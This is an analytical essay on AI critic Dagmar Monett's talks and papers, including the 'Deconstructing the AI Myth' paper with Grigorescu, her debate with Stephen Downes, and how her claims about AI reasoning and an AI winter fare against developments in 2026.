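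Many researchers may not have had such an aim. In *Research Community Perspectives on “Intelligence” and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 researchers in language processing, machine learning, cognitive science and related fields. Respondents agreed most on three criteria of intelligence: generalization, adaptability and reasoning. Reasoning was thus still central to what researchers meant by intelligence, although the word "reason" had been fading from the IJCAI papers. Only 29% considered the language systems of the time intelligent, and 16.2%, or about 49 people, saw developing intelligent systems as a goal of their research.

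## How did Monett come to public debate about AI, and what is the argument?

Monett spoke publicly for several years about what intelligence is before she spoke much about what AI does to people. Her CV lists keynotes and panels from 2014 onwards, and HWR Berlin lists the dates and titles of her talks from 2018 to 2023. The change of subject is clear from the titles, though they don't show what she said.

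Her early audiences came largely from industry. In October 2018 she discussed the arguments for and against different definitions of machine intelligence at a machine-learning conference in London. Three weeks later in Frankfurt, she asked whether AI could "be freed from the misinterpretations heaped upon it". In May 2019 she gave a keynote on the problems of intelligence research at the Rise of AI conference in Berlin.

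These talks grew out of her work with Lewis, and she was not an opponent of AI. Her Rise of AI speaker profile, *Prof. Dr. Dagmar Monett*, lists "understanding and solving intelligence" as her particular interest. On her page on the course platform iversity, *Dagmar Monett*, she described AGISI's purpose as understanding intelligence "in order to build beneficial AI". In October 2020 she was still offering companies a recipe for "doing it well".

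In 2021 Monett also spoke to policy audiences. On 10 May she took part in an online event on education in an "AI-driven economy", hosted by the office of Dragoş Tudorache, a member of the European Parliament. On 14 June she spoke about AI in education during the Covid-19 crisis to the European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU's institutions. She also gave a keynote for a Spanish university on 9 June, called "The I in AI (or why there is still none)". She was still talking about definitions, but now her title also claimed that AI was not yet intelligent.

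In June 2022 Monett gave a keynote in Ingolstadt titled "AI: The biggest challenges ahead are not the technological ones". On 18 October she gave a keynote in Strasbourg for the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation, on the "myth" of AI in education and the path forward. The conference examined how AI in education affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Monett was therefore criticising AI in schools before ChatGPT came out the following month.

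She spent that winter on a research project about the "promises, fallacies, and pitfalls" of AI. The project probably influenced the 2024 paper with Grigorescu, since much of that paper is about fallacies.

### The argument of *Deconstructing the AI Myth*

Monett and Bogdan Grigorescu published the paper in October 2024, in the proceedings of a European conference on e-learning. Grigorescu worked at eBay and had led teams that automated work with AI on a large scale, according to the biographies they supplied. The paper is analytical and reports no new data, so its case depends on its reasoning and the literature it cites.

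Monett and Grigorescu start from the view that AI is software and that "no magic is behind it". They borrow from Winograd and Flores, who in 1986 described five levels of a computer system, from circuits up to high-level languages. They suggest that people who hype AI often fail to understand at least one of these levels. That may explain some hype, but not all of it, because some of the boldest claims about AI come from people who build it.

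Next they list ten factors behind the AI boom. The obvious ones are chips, data, algorithms and investment. They add the badly paid people who label data and moderate content, whom accounts of AI often leave out. The other five are courses, self-declared instructors, the flood of conferences and papers, platforms for sharing code, and marketing and media.

Monett and Grigorescu say that advances in computer science contributed least, since the basic ideas of neural networks date from the 1950s to the 1980s. This is hard to accept because the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT, dates from 2017, and more chips and data would probably not have turned a 1980s network into a useful chatbot. Monett and Grigorescu also don't measure any of the ten factors, so they have no basis for ranking one of them last.

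The paper is mainly about *algorithmification*, which means handing more and more human decisions and activities to algorithms. Hilbert had already used the word in the title of a 2022 handbook chapter, which the paper quotes. The paper attributes this process to the *optimisation fallacy*, the mistaken belief that the best way to understand and run a complex society is to simplify it, split it up and optimise the pieces.

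An example that is not from the paper shows what can go wrong. A university admits 1,000 students, of whom 800 graduate, and wants to improve its completion rate of 80%. A program identifies 200 applicants who each have a 50% chance of graduating. If the university rejects them, it loses 100 graduates and 100 dropouts:

$$\frac{800}{1000} = 80\% \quad\longrightarrow\quad \frac{700}{800} = 87.5\%$$

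The rate has improved, but 100 people who would have earned a degree no longer get one. The calculation is correct, but the university has made education worse by the standard most people care about.

Somebody has to choose what to optimise, and in the paper's account that choice belongs to "a few unelected players" who control the data and the technology, with little say for the people who supply the data. This objection would still apply if, as a defender of optimisation could argue, the university chose the wrong target and should have maximised the number of graduates. Monett knows this kind of problem well, since her doctoral system let users weight several criteria against one another. The paper's point about power is more convincing than the fallacy itself, which few engineers would endorse in such a general form.

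They also describe a *machine intelligence fallacy*. In their view, the concept of machine intelligence is "fundamentally wishful", and words like "understanding" and "reasoning" lead people to expect too much. They draw on Drew McDermott, an AI researcher who in 1976 criticized "wishful mnemonics", the habit of naming parts of a program after the abilities one hopes they have. Calling a procedure "understand" doesn't make the program understand anything. The warning is a good one, but a flattering name doesn't show that an ability is missing either, so one has to test the program to find out.

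Monett and Grigorescu's remedy is *critical AI literacy*, which covers not only what AI is and how to use it, but also why one might refuse to use it, who profits, and which rights it may erode. They want it in national curricula at every level, from school to vocational training. They also want people affected by a system to help design and test it, and the law to hold its makers accountable. They reject the idea that regulation necessarily holds back innovation, because other industries innovate under strict rules.

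Suppose a school is considering a program that marks essays. A class could submit the same essay twice under different names and compare the marks, which takes some technical understanding. It could also find out whether the vendor keeps the essays, and then discuss whether the school needs the program at all, which is a question about the purpose of a school.

### From critical literacy to refusal

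In 2024 Monett and Grigorescu still advised readers to "try out new products, tools, and frameworks", and to learn that some don't deserve the attention. A year later she was calling for people to refuse AI. One reason she and Paquet gave was that companies build AI systems from human work without permission. She also joined Guest and colleagues in rejecting the claim that all students now need AI.

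*Against the “Against”*, a 2025 post on the statistics blog Replication Index, argues against Guest and colleagues that AI can benefit science if people use it properly, for instance by "accelerating learning" and "enhancing equity". It even suggests that they might have gained from a critical dialogue with an AI. The objection has force against a general refusal of AI, but less against the complaint that universities adopt these products without asking whether they need them.

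In March 2026, Guersenzvaig and Monett turned to universities' own rules in *When Responsibility Enables Ethics Washing*. They coined the term "Responsible Realism" for institutions that acknowledge the harms of commercial AI, promote it anyway, and leave individual users to deal with them. A hypothetical guideline of this kind might warn that a chatbot invents sources, recommend it, and tell students to check every source themselves. If something goes wrong, the student is at fault, and neither the university nor the company has to answer for it.

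Guersenzvaig and Monett analysed passages from several guidelines, which they chose as critical cases. This method can show that the pattern exists, but not how common it is. In a Copenhagen lecture on the same idea, Monett added that "being aware of the harms alone does not reduce them", which is a fair criticism of a guideline that only lists them.

Monett's most detailed recent statement is *On machine unintelligence and ethical principles* (2026), a reply to Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning. Downes had argued against the idea of a global consensus on ethical principles for AI, and holds that explainability and accountability "aren't even ethical principles at all". Monett objected that he had taken his list of principles from Google's AI search without giving his search terms or the original sources. That is a serious flaw in a scholarly article. But the literature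 she recommends instead partly supports him. Jobin and colleagues compared 84 sets of guidelines in 2019 and found no principle common to all of them, although many converged on five, including transparency and privacy.

Monett now argues that data-hungry AI is "unethical" at its core because it relies on work taken without consent and on exploited labour. In her view, no benefit can excuse this, and nobody can make such a system ethical afterwards. Her argument depends on the premise that wrongs in making a product also make it wrong to use. Many people reject that premise for phones and clothes, which they keep buying while demanding better working conditions. The argument also wouldn't apply to a new system whose makers had licensed their data and paid their workers properly.

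### What has Monett said about extinction risk?

Monett doesn't appear to have said publicly whether AI could cause human extinction, or how likely that is. Her closest remarks are about exaggeration in how people talk about AI. In the Copenhagen abstract she criticized "anthropomorphic and dystopian views" for crediting machines with abilities they lack, and she and Grigorescu described the hype as "doom-loaded".

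According to HWR Berlin, she and Fenton published a conference paper in 2023 subtitled "moving towards a future where AI benefits – rather than destroys – humanity". "Destroys" could be a figure of speech, so the subtitle doesn't establish whether she thinks AI could literally destroy humanity. The harms she writes about at length are ones she considers already present, such as discrimination, surveillance, exploitation and damage to learning.

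### How do the claims hold up in late 2026?

Monett and Grigorescu wrote in 2024 that the AI field was "slowly imploding" and that the next AI winter, which they define as a period of disappointment with major funding cuts, "might be around the corner". Funding has soared instead. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend up to about $740 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to company figures that Fortune reported that October in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*. The field was not imploding, but Monett and Grigorescu said only that a winter "might" be close, and a boom of this size could still end in a crash.

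They also wrote that "local" winters were already under way in almost every part of AI except machine learning. High total spending doesn't refute this, since the money could all be going to machine learning. But they gave no funding figures for the other subfields, so the claim remains open.

The claim about reasoning has held up less well. In June, Leiden University (2026) quoted the physicist Robbert Dijkgraaf as saying that "automated proof generation and machine-generated reasoning" were fundamentally affecting mathematics. In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. Retraction Watch reported that month, in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, that three had a sign error. The Xena Project reported in November that about 45% of the manuscripts came with code that lets a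 computer check the proof.

In 2024 Monett and Grigorescu listed machine "reasoning" among unscientific claims, but that no longer holds. Each step in a proof must follow from what came before, so a program that finds a valid proof for a problem nobody had solved has done what people ordinarily call reasoning.

They had also written that the mathematical formulations behind algorithms "cannot cope with novelty". ARC-AGI-3 tests something close to coping with novelty by putting a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. The best models scored under 1% when it launched in March 2026. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. "Cannot" was therefore too strong, although success in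 a game doesn't guarantee good judgement about a society.

Monett doesn't appear to have replied to these results. Her paper on machine unintelligence, which the journal accepted on 24 March 2026, came before most of them, but it contains two arguments she could use. She wrote that machines can't reason, plan or summarize "at least as humans do", and that people who credit machines with such abilities must prove it. She also pointed out that human reviewers don't review by multiplying matrices.

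The point about matrices isn't enough to support her claim. A chess program doesn't choose moves as a grandmaster does, but it still plays chess. The words "as humans do" make her claim easier to defend. Some of the criteria she takes from the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, such as consciousness and self-awareness, have nothing to do with whether a proof is correct. But she wanted to tell teachers and the public which abilities they shouldn't expect from machines, and for that purpose what a machine can do matters more than how it does it.

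Her claims about power and accountability don't have this problem. If a bank's program wrongly refuses someone a loan, that person needs a human who must explain and correct the decision, however clever the program is. Downes argued that one can't have both accountability and data protection for the same data. Monett answered that a social media platform can hold users to its rules without passing their data to outsiders. Monett's argument is stronger, since one counterexample is enough to refute such a general claim.

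The same holds for labour, because if a company underpays the people who label its data, a better model doesn't make up their wages. But Monett and Grigorescu claimed that no well-intended use of AI outweighs its dangers. That claim does depend on what AI can do, because a system that helped to cure a common disease would add a great deal to the benefits.

Monett and Downes are both partly right about energy. Downes wrote that AI's power use is "not even a rounding error" in total human energy consumption. Monett replied with an estimate by de Vries-Gao that AI systems could have caused between 32.6 and 79.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions in 2025, comparable to New York City's emissions. The world emits roughly 38 billion tonnes a year from fossil fuels, so AI's share would be about 0.1% to 0.2%. That is small, as Downes said, but large enough to matter for climate policy and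 for people living near data centres.

Monett wrote that AI products aimed at schools are "predestined to harm". Her evidence includes *Generative AI can harm learning*, a 2024 study by Bastani and colleagues of school students practising mathematics. Students who had practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse in a later exam without it than students who had never had one. This supports her concern, but the study also tested a version that gave hints, written with teachers, instead of answers, and this largely removed the harm.
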